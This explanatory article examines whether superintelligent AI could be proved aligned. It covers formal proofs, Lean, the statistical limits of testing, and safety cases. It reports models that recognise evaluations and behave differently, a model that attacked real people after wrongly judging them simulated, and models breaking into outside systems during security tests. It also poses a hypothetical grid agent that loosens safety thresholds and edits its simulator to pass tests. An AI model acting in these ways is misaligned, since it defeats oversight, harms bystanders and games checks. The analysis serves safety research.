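# Provably aligned superintelligence and formal guarantees for AI systems built from human-level components

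## What do superintelligence, alignment and proof mean here?

A provably aligned superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds human ability across most fields, with a mathematical proof that its goals, or at least its behaviour, are what its designers or users intend. Building one is a goal of AI safety research, but nobody has produced such a proof for any general-purpose AI system. Whether anybody could depends a good deal on how one defines "superintelligence", "aligned" and "proof".

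A superintelligence might be a single mind or an organisation of thousands or millions of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), each about as able as a skilled person. A proof looks more achievable for an organisation, because people have long experience of checking work at their own level. They might prove something about one human-level agent and then extend the result to the whole organisation, though most of the difficulty is in extending it.

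### Superintelligence and its three forms

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable humans in almost every area, including scientific creativity, social skills and wisdom. The definition leaves open how it is built, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because, in his view, they are not intellects and they do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a real-time conversation.

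Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made room for groups. It distinguishes three forms, which a reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. Its builders can improve it by adding members or by organising them better.
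- A quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that humans cannot perform in practice, as humans manage tasks that other animals cannot.

The forms of superintelligence suit different work. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. A collective needs tasks that can be split into parallel parts, and communication between its members adds overhead. The guide suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective one can. In the long run the differences may matter less, since each form could build the others.

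Collective superintelligence is the form that applies to organisations of human-level agents. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* page, Bostrom defines it as a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system in many broad areas. An organisation of human-level agents therefore qualifies if its joint performance is high enough. Corporations come closest among existing organisations, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains, but they fall short because Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups.

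*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons to expect software to become superintelligent even though companies have not. Operators can copy a program together with everything it has learned, run the copies faster as hardware improves, and let them exchange information faster than people in any office could. An AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, which would remove much of the need for layers of management. Such close communication would also weaken Bostrom's objection that you can't hold a conversation with the scientific community, since you might well be able to hold one with a group this closely connected.

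Genewein and colleagues hold that a superintelligence should at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They allow that one such system may consist of millions of instances, and they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of greatly accelerated human-level systems would amount to superintelligence. They are less sure how combining systems would produce the gain. Human groups benefit from their members' different skills, and it remains an open question how far a collective of near-identical language models can do the same.

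A recent case suggests what large groups of agents can already do. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on closely related equations, asked whether drafts he had put into OpenAI's coding tool had helped. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw his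 work, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

How the agents were organised mattered as well as how many there were. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours, and the staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that result. The staff also occasionally used a coding tool to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to the others. So people steered the effort, but they can hardly have followed it in detail, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages before reaching the proof, or more than eight a second.

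The case is an imperfect example of collective superintelligence because it covers only mathematics, and the definition requires many fields. The agents also ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than its public GPT‑6 Astra, so nothing shows that the individual agents were only human-level. But the run does show that a very large group of agents can do in days what mathematicians had failed to do for about ninety years.

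### Alignment of goals and alignment of behaviour

A system is aligned if its goals, or at least its behaviour, are what its designers or users intend. A system can behave as intended while pursuing a different goal. For example, one bookkeeping agent might aim to keep accurate accounts and another to pass audits. As long as an auditor might open any page, both keep accurate accounts, and nobody could tell them apart by reading the ledgers. The second agent's behaviour is aligned only under these conditions, because its goal is not aligned. If the audits stop, it has no more reason to be accurate.

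Most current alignment research deals with behaviour. Scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading AI systems have, and it is difficult to check a goal that one cannot identify. Proving a theorem about a system's goals is harder still, because it requires a mathematical definition of what it means for a system with billions of numerical parameters to have a goal. Behaviour is easier to define because it is a matter of which actions follow which inputs. The broader a guarantee about behaviour is, the closer it comes to a guarantee about goals. For example, a proof that an agent keeps accurate accounts in every circumstance, audited or not, would exclude an agent that only wants to pass audits.

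For an organisation, it may be unclear whose goals are at issue. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), a paper on when a group of agents counts as one agent, raises the possibility of several simple AI systems inadvertently forming a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member. If that can happen, knowing each agent's goals is not enough to determine what the organisation as a whole will pursue.

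### Proofs and the programs that check them

A proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions by steps that each follow a fixed rule. The conclusion is about a mathematical object, such as a number, an equation, or a program with a precisely defined meaning. Euclid's theorems about triangles, for example, are true of ideal triangles, and a surveyor can use them on a triangular field to the extent that its edges are straight. Similarly, a theorem about an AI system holds for a mathematical description of the system, and it applies to the actual system if the description is accurate.

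Long proofs often contain mistakes, and a proof about a large AI system would be very long. Mathematicians and programmers use proof checkers to catch such mistakes, and Lean is currently the most prominent one. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lean dates from 2013, when Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft to prove that programs are correct.

A user begins by writing definitions and the statement of a theorem in Lean's formal language. A person, an automated search routine or an AI model then searches for a proof. The search ends in a proof term, an object that spells out the whole argument, and a small program called the kernel checks it against the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel applies the same check wherever the term came from, so the searcher doesn't have to be reliable. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this with cryptography, where one party produces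 a short piece of evidence and another verifies it efficiently. Such evidence is called a certificate, and the procedure that checks it is called a verifier.

The OpenAI agents' proof was written out in Lean and checked this way, which took a further 17 hours. As a result, nobody has to trust the agents or read their 2.7 million messages to know that the argument is valid. Lean can also check proofs about software. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The translation passed the library's test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

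Lean's kernel can establish that a proof supports a statement as written, but not that the statement is the one its author had in mind, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* makes the same point about AI-written mathematics, where people still have to confirm that the formal statement is equivalent to the theorem they wanted.

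The risk is greater when the proof's author might be trying to deceive. For such cases, which explicitly include "unaligned AI", the Lean Language Reference recommends a stricter procedure. A trusted person first writes a file that contains only the statements to prove. The untrusted party then submits proofs, and a tool called comparator checks that the statements match exactly, that the proofs use only permitted axioms, and that several independently written kernels all accept them. One still has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and the sealed environment in which it builds the submission work properly, that no single bug affects all the kernels, and that the person who wrote the statements made no error.

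### A small guarantee, worked through

Suppose a thermostat program reads a room's temperature once a minute and switches a heater on or off. Its owner wants the room never to exceed 25 °C.

The program's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A policy can be random and can depend on everything an agent has observed so far, so mathematicians write it as a function that takes this history and returns a probability for each available action. The thermostat's much simpler policy turns the heater on for the next minute if the latest reading is 23 °C or lower, and off otherwise.

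The specification is a precise statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. Here, the specification is that T ≤ 25 at every moment, where T is the temperature.

Neither of these describes how the heater affects the room, so the proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The assumptions here are that the sensor is accurate, that the room starts at 25 °C or below, that within a minute the heater raises the temperature at most 2 degrees above the last reading, and that the temperature does not rise when the heater is off.

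The proof goes minute by minute. Suppose the latest reading is at most 25. If it is 23 or lower, the heater runs and the temperature reaches at most 23 + 2 = 25 before the next reading. If it is above 23, the heater stays off and the temperature stays at or below the reading. Either way, the temperature stays at or below 25 for the whole minute, including at the next reading, so the same argument applies to each following minute for as long as the program runs. This proof would be a certificate if it were written out in Lean. The theorem it establishes is a formal guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, given the stated assumptions.

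The owner could still end up too hot or too cold. On a hot afternoon the sun may heat the room to 28 °C with the heater off. The proof contains no error, but one of its assumptions was false. The specification is also incomplete, because a program that never switches the heater on satisfies it but leaves the owner cold. Both problems are easy to see and fix in a thermostat. For a system that acts across the whole economy, writing the right specification and an accurate world model may be harder than finding the proof.

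### Two routes to a guarantee

One way to obtain a guarantee is to verify a finished system. Engineers build or train the system by whatever method works best, then look for a proof that its policy meets the specification. However, the proof may have to cover an enormous system that nobody designed to be understood.

The alternative is to build the system from trusted parts. Engineers first establish a guarantee about each component, then join the components so that the guarantee survives. K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on such designs for years. His *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) proposes shrinking a powerful learning system to the smallest version that can still learn, which would remove most of its knowledge of the world. Developers would teach separate copies of this version one narrow subject each, such as theorem proving or aircraft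 design, and control what information each copy receives, before combining the specialists into a system with broader abilities.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, widened the idea into what he called comprehensive AI services, a large and growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text. Some of these services develop new ones. Together they could reach a superintelligent level without any single agent in charge, whereas most earlier writing had pictured a superintelligence as one rational agent pursuing a goal. Drexler wrote that this approach eases the problem of controlling advanced AI but does not remove it.

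Drexler's specialists may far exceed human ability within their subjects. Other proposals keep every part at human level. In Paul Christiano's amplification, for example, many copies of a human-level assistant work together to answer questions too hard for any one of them. Such proposals appeal partly because of the hope that if every part behaves like a conscientious person, the whole system will behave like an organisation of conscientious people.

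Whether that hope is justified depends on which properties are compositional, meaning that the whole has them whenever each of its parts does. Some clearly are. For example, if no component ever sends data out of the building, neither does the system. But Drexler himself warned in 2015 that designers might combine safe components into a risky system, and the thermostat example shows how this can happen. If two thermostats share a room, each with its own heater and its own valid proof, both heaters come on at 23 °C, each adds 2 degrees, and the room reaches 27. The proofs don't rule this out because each proof applies only when nothing else is heating the room.

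## What does a proof show that testing cannot?

The thermostat's owner could have watched the room for a week instead of relying on a proof. One reading a minute gives 10,080 readings, and if none is above 25 °C, the owner has some reason for confidence. Most of the evidence about today's AI systems comes from running a system many times and counting how often it does something wrong. These counts support precise conclusions about conditions like those of the test, but much weaker ones about other conditions. They may be very little help in judging a system that can notice when somebody is testing it.

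### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at the 95% confidence level, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so this upper bound is p ≈ 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

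After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. That may be good enough for a spell-checker, but a system that people use a billion times could fail 300,000 times at that rate. The tester would need three billion trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one expected failure in a billion uses.

Some serious failures are so rare that testing can easily miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 10,000 trials would show no such failure about four times in five. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and searched about 481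 million transcripts of many kinds without finding any others as severe, which puts the rate over that larger set at about one in 120 million.

The two rates differ so much because they describe different populations. The rule of three likewise holds only if the trials come from the same distribution as later use, so an owner can't use a week of thermostat readings from January to draw conclusions about July. The trials must also be independent. If a tester produces 10,000 prompts by varying 100 templates, the prompts may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, so the bound would be 3% instead of 0.03%.

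Finally, the system must behave the same whether or not somebody is testing it. Even fairly simple machines can behave differently during a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to run their full emission controls only when the software detected an emissions test.

### Models that recognise tests

Leading AI models often suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on tests the institute runs on models before release. In 96% of episodes in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

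A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its output. Anthropic researchers looked for this suspicion with interpretability tools, which try to read information from a model's internal activity. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that they found it in about 29% of the behavioural-test transcripts of an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

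Anthropic tried to count the cases in which Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This figure and AISI's 96% measure different things, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

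Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of trials and, in the worst case, always behaves perfectly when it does. Then only 400 of 10,000 clean trials provide information about how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The bound rises to 3/400, or 0.75%, which allows 7.5 million failures in a billion uses. If the model suspects a test every time, there is no bound. AISI's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but a clean test record could not rule it out.

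A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse as well as better, so testers cannot treat their results as a lower limit on bad conduct. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

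Good results are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but the two Claude models they compared could tell evaluations from real deployment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the difference.

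### Policies that agree on everything tested

Testers can make their tests more realistic, but even the best tests have a limit. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) starts from the fact that any test covers only finitely many histories of observations and actions. If two policies choose the same actions with the same probabilities on every history the test can produce, whatever signs of testing the agent notices, the test cannot distinguish them, even if they differ on some other history.

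The probability of a particular test transcript is the product of the probabilities that the tester sends each message and that the policy gives each reply. These probabilities are the same for both policies, so every transcript is equally likely under both, and so is any score that the tester computes from transcripts. The test therefore cannot distinguish the policies, however many times the tester repeats it.

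The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as conditional, not universal. Its force depends on whether a system might really have a policy with a special case for tests. One could reply that training tends to favour simple policies, and that such a policy is less simple than one that always behaves well. The theorem is compatible with that reply, but the extra confidence would then come from a belief about training, not from the tests.

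Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails always line the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut where they are not. In 100,000 test runs each, the safe agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%, so the worse agent scored marginally better. In deployment, the safe agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.381%.

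In a further experiment, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions marked an evaluation and another when they marked deployment. It chose correctly on every unseen prompt. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds. It had apparently learned to react to particular wording rather than to evaluations as such, so a tester who varied the wording would have noticed something odd. Because Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained the model to switch, the experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a policy, but not that they tend to.

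How well must testers hide a test? Santos-Grueiro derives a bound. Let I be the amount of information that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test, and let V be the largest possible difference between the probability of any action in testing and in deployment. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

If nothing gives the test away, I is 0, so V is 0 and the agent behaves the same in both settings. But even a small leak can spoil the guarantee. The formula guarantees that V is below 0.0003, the failure rate that 10,000 clean trials allow, only if I is below 0.000000045. If the agent recognises the test perfectly, I is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the permitted leak is roughly one fifteen-millionth of that. An agent may well change its behaviour far less than the formula allows, but the tester would need some other reason to think so.

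### What a proof covers and what it leaves out

A proof avoids this limit because it is based on the program itself as well as its behaviour. If an agent violates its specification on even one possible history, however rare, no valid proof can show that it satisfies the specification on all possible histories.

Even a simple routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years, while a proof of correctness can cover them in a few pages. If a program breaks a rule such as "never send customer data", watching it for long enough will reveal the violation, but no finite period of good behaviour shows that it will never break the rule. A proof can show this for particular programs, but *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no checking procedure can do so for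 every safe program, a limit closely related to Rice's theorem.

The seL4 operating-system kernel allows a direct comparison of proof and testing. A kernel is the core program that controls what other software on a computer may do. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires. While proving that the code matched the detailed design, they found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automated code analysis had found only 16 of them. Most of the 160 were mundane, such as typing errors and misreadings of the design.

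That proof covers every input, but only for a mathematical model of the kernel. It assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the hardware worked as described, and that the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code contained no errors. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors by checking the compiled program directly, but the hardware assumption remains. The model also leaves out timing, so the correctness proof does not rule out timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

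Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such gaps in three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose designers had proved that groups of computers running them would stay coordinated. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports 16 bugs, including ones that crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

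Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the coordination protocols, which are notoriously difficult to get right and which the proofs covered. The proofs had evidently worked, and the remaining bugs were where the designers had assumed something instead of proving it. This gave the researchers a good idea of where to test, so they built a testing toolkit aimed at the boundaries of the verified code. It could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

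### When a mathematical assumption falls

Besides assumptions about the physical world or unverified code, such as those about disks and compilers, a proof can depend on an unproved mathematical statement. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the most widely used. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n. A stronger version covered conditions of any fixed length and held that no algorithm improves on trying all 2ⁿ combinations by a fixed exponential factor.

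In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The proof also refuted the stronger version of the hypothesis.

Many published theorems had used one of the two hypotheses to show that some other problem is hard. One such problem is computing the edit distance between two texts, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one into the other. The standard algorithm takes about n² steps for texts of length n, and Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved in 2015 that no algorithm is substantially faster if the strong version holds. Their proof is still valid, but its premise is now known to be false, so it neither rules out a much faster method nor provides one.

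Confidence in the hypothesis had come largely from decades of failed attempts to find a faster algorithm. Those failures were more like a clean test record than a proof, and they had a similar weakness, because the people who tried may not have looked in the right places. Any guarantee for an AI system that assumes a computational problem is hard, as many guarantees in cryptography do, has the same weakness.

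### Safety cases

In practice, an argument that a system is safe needs proofs for some steps and tests for others. Engineers set out such arguments in a safety case. It starts with the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, then breaks that claim into smaller ones until direct evidence supports each of them. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

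Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent on its servers will not leak customer records. It might prove that the operating-system kernel lets the agent reach the network only through a gateway program, and that the gateway forwards only messages in an approved format. It could then test whether the network hardware works as the proofs assume. Testing suits the hardware because a network card normally works the same way during a test as in use, but the agent might recognise a test and behave differently, so the company uses proofs to limit what it can send. Neither proof rules out the agent hiding records inside approved messages, so the safety case would still have to address that risk.

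Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument a developer could make that an AI system is safe. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls may be strong enough to prevent one, the system may be trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers may judge it safe. Only the argument from trustworthiness requires evidence that the system is aligned.

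Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much of the structure of a safety case. One of its main claims is that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected. Four weaker claims support this, each with a verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, models that Anthropic trained adversarially, the training processes of the covered models, and an alignment assessment of those models.

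Four moderately strong arguments add up to a very strong one only if they are unlikely to fail together. Two lines of evidence that each mislead 10% of the time will both mislead only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but as much as 10% of the time if the errors have a common cause. One such cause could be that models recognize when they are being tested. The report lists as a limitation that this may be more common than Anthropic believes. If so, it would weaken the assessment of the current models. It would also weaken the evidence from experience, to the extent that Anthropic judged earlier models by similar tests.

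## What would a proof of alignment have to establish?

The phrase "proof of alignment" can refer to four quite different claims. Suppose a utility company wants a superintelligent agent to run a national power grid. Someone might prove that:

- an aligned superintelligence could exist at all
- a certain training method produces aligned agents, except with some small stated probability
- the particular agent the company has bought is aligned
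- a particular action the agent proposes, such as switching off a line for repair, is acceptable

A proof that aligned superintelligence could exist does not show whether the company's own agent is aligned. A theorem about the training method is more informative, but if the method fails once in a thousand runs, the agent the company bought may have come from a failed run.

Proofs about single actions establish the least, and grid operators already do something similar. Before taking a line out of service, they calculate whether the remaining lines could carry the load if another failed. The guaranteed safe AI approach would extend such checks to AI systems in general. But actions that are acceptable individually can combine badly, like those of the two thermostats that shared a room. So the company mainly needs a proof about its own agent, covering everything the agent might do.

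### Could an aligned superintelligence exist?

The existence claim is the easiest to support, because one can argue for it without showing how to build anything. One argument starts from physical limits on how much information a finite region of space can hold. If these limits apply, a machine that runs for a limited time can receive only finitely many input sequences. A lookup table could then describe its whole behaviour, with each row listing one input sequence and the machine's response to it.

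There is a best outcome that a group of human advisers could bring about by giving instructions. Some table contains exactly those instructions, so some program would bring about the same outcome. The argument is nonconstructive, meaning it shows that such a program exists without identifying it. Nobody could build the table either, because covering every 1,000-bit message would take about 10³⁰¹ rows, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

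One objection is that this program need not be a superintelligence. It gives the answers that a group of people would have given, and the argument never shows that it is more intelligent than they are. A defender can reply that "superintelligence" has no agreed precise definition, and that a program which achieves the best possible outcome does everything anyone could want from a superintelligence. But this reply makes the conclusion true more or less by definition. People who doubt that superintelligence can be aligned want to know whether a system far more capable than any person is compatible with a good outcome.

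A simpler and better answer to them is that a system that can do more than people can also hold back, or do only what a careful group of people would do. If "aligned" means only that the system does not make things notably worse, it is hard to see why an aligned superintelligence would be impossible. However, this argument does not give the company a way to tell whether its own agent holds back.

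### The links in a proof about one system

A proof that the company's agent is aligned must establish that the specification captures what people want, the world model matches the world, the policy satisfies the specification in that model, and the hardware and code carry out the policy. It must also establish that all this remains true as the agent learns or changes itself.

The specification can fail even when the agent meets it perfectly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent that maintains a power grid's control software. Its objective rewards it for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid now scores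 very well on the objective but is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The world model can fail by leaving something out. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while carrying less than their rated load, which helped start a blackout that affected about 50 million people. One could have proved these lines safe with a world model that included every line's rating but no trees. For a superintelligent agent, the model would also have to include people, who may attack the grid, change how they use electricity, or come to rely on the agent's advice.

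Showing that the policy satisfies the specification is a purely mathematical task and the only step that a proof checker such as Lean can fully verify. It may still be very hard. A grid with 300 switches has about 10⁹⁰ possible configurations, so the proof has to cover large classes of them at once.

The policy is a mathematical function, but the agent is a program running on chips, so the two can behave differently. Chips round numbers, so a large neural network can give slightly different results depending on the order in which the chips add them. A circuit breaker may also stick when the agent signals it to open. Engineers can prove part of the match between a mathematical description and a running system, as they did for the seL4 kernel, but they still have to assume that the hardware works as described.

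Finally, suppose the company retrains the agent every month on new data. The retrained agent has a different policy, so the old proof no longer applies. The company could stop the agent from learning, prove the result again after each change, or prove once that no permitted change can break the guarantee. The last option is the most attractive for an agent that rewrites its own code, though proofs about self-modification have their own difficulties.

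If each of the five links has at most a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 5%. A machine-checked proof that the policy satisfies the specification would reduce this bound only to 4%.

### Doing nothing, and having the right goal

A specification that requires only that the agent never overload a line has the same gap as the thermostat's. An agent could satisfy it by blacking out the whole country, or by doing nothing and leaving everything to the human operators. Marklund and colleagues point out that a company whose superintelligent agent does nothing keeps the grid it had. Even random actions would be unlikely to cause a disaster, because getting a harmful change into the grid's software takes considerable competence.

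So a proof that an agent never does certain bad things is of little use without some assurance that it also does good. The company might add a requirement that the agent meet demand 99.99% of the time. But after a storm, the agent may be unable to supply everyone without overloading a line. The specification then has to include an order in which districts lose power, and engineers cannot settle that order by calculation because it depends on values.

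A claim about the agent's behaviour avoids the problem of identifying its goal. It may seem simpler to require that the agent have the right goal, such as keeping people safely supplied, and to leave the details to its judgement, but agents with different goals can behave alike, as the two bookkeeping agents did. The possibility of mistakes makes a goal even harder to identify. An agent that cuts power to one district every evening may want to save money and be good at it, or it may want to supply everyone and be bad at it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human power to override AI systems, notes that one cannot infer both an agent's goal and its rationality from its behaviour without normative assumptions. Even a complete record of what the agent would do in every possible situation would therefore fit more than one goal.

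It is also unclear whether a trained system has a goal to find. Developers often stop training a system before they deploy it, and from then on it does not explicitly maximise its training objective. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it were maximising an objective, and Marklund and colleagues leave open under what conditions such a system would be safe.

### How much would a specification have to contain?

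Marklund and colleagues also try to calculate how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. In their model, a function r\* assigns every possible outcome its true value, a number between −1 and 1. The agent does not know r\*, so it maximises a substitute, r̂, which the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment.

One way to define catastrophic performance is to compare a system's performance with two baselines. A policy chosen in complete ignorance is mostly harmless, like a robot that moves its joints at random and falls over. A very capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective is much more dangerous, because it may rearrange the world to suit that objective. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between the two baselines.

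Their main theorem says that to stay above this threshold, r̂ must contain at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ q)

bits of information about r\*. Here q is slightly more than the expected true value of maximising an arbitrary objective, and D is a standard measure of how far apart the probabilities V† and q are. It grows as q shrinks. For each outcome, one can ask how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest such probability, averaged over possible environments. It matters because most of the good outcomes a designer could name will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to provide many alternatives.

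For example, if V† is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information about preferences, but perhaps not an impossible amount for a company that trains its systems on terabytes of text. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing one completely. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, about seven bits would be enough. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are among all those a superintelligence might bring about, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

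The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns how bad one blackout is learns nothing about how bad another would be. An extension allows for groups of outcomes that all have the same value, and the bound has the same form, with groups in place of single outcomes. Neither version covers an agent that keeps asking people what they want, or rules about actions themselves, such as "never change the protection settings".

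Limiting the agent's capabilities is another option. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, however little information the designer provides, some objective does better than the ignorant policy if the agent pursues it weakly enough. The theorem doesn't establish how weakly the agent must pursue it, and a weaker agent may also be less useful.

### Outcomes people have no concepts for

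This model assumes that r\* has a value for every outcome, including outcomes nobody has thought of. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts that human preferences extend so far. He argues that a superintelligence will have options that people could not have imagined and that fit human concepts awkwardly at best. Since people cannot give examples of such options, he considers a case in which ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests.

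In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to ant colonies just to kill them at once. The ants could not have anticipated this, and nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is. In another story, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. This question may have no answer, because ants with that understanding would hardly be ants any more.

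A specification written in human concepts could permit something terrible that nobody had words for, or forbid the most useful things a superintelligence could do. Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that it would require solving all the problems of philosophy. He does not think the task is hopeless, because computer scientists often find decent solutions to problems they cannot solve perfectly.

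Conitzer also accepts that many researchers may have a less extreme system in mind, perhaps one that understands only what people could learn by working together over a few generations. People could still usefully take part in such a system's decisions. An organisation of human-level agents might be like this, because a person could in principle follow each member's work. But he sees no good reason to be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. Another response is to set a weaker standard, for instance by calling an AI organisation aligned if it governs as well as people would.

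### Less demanding targets

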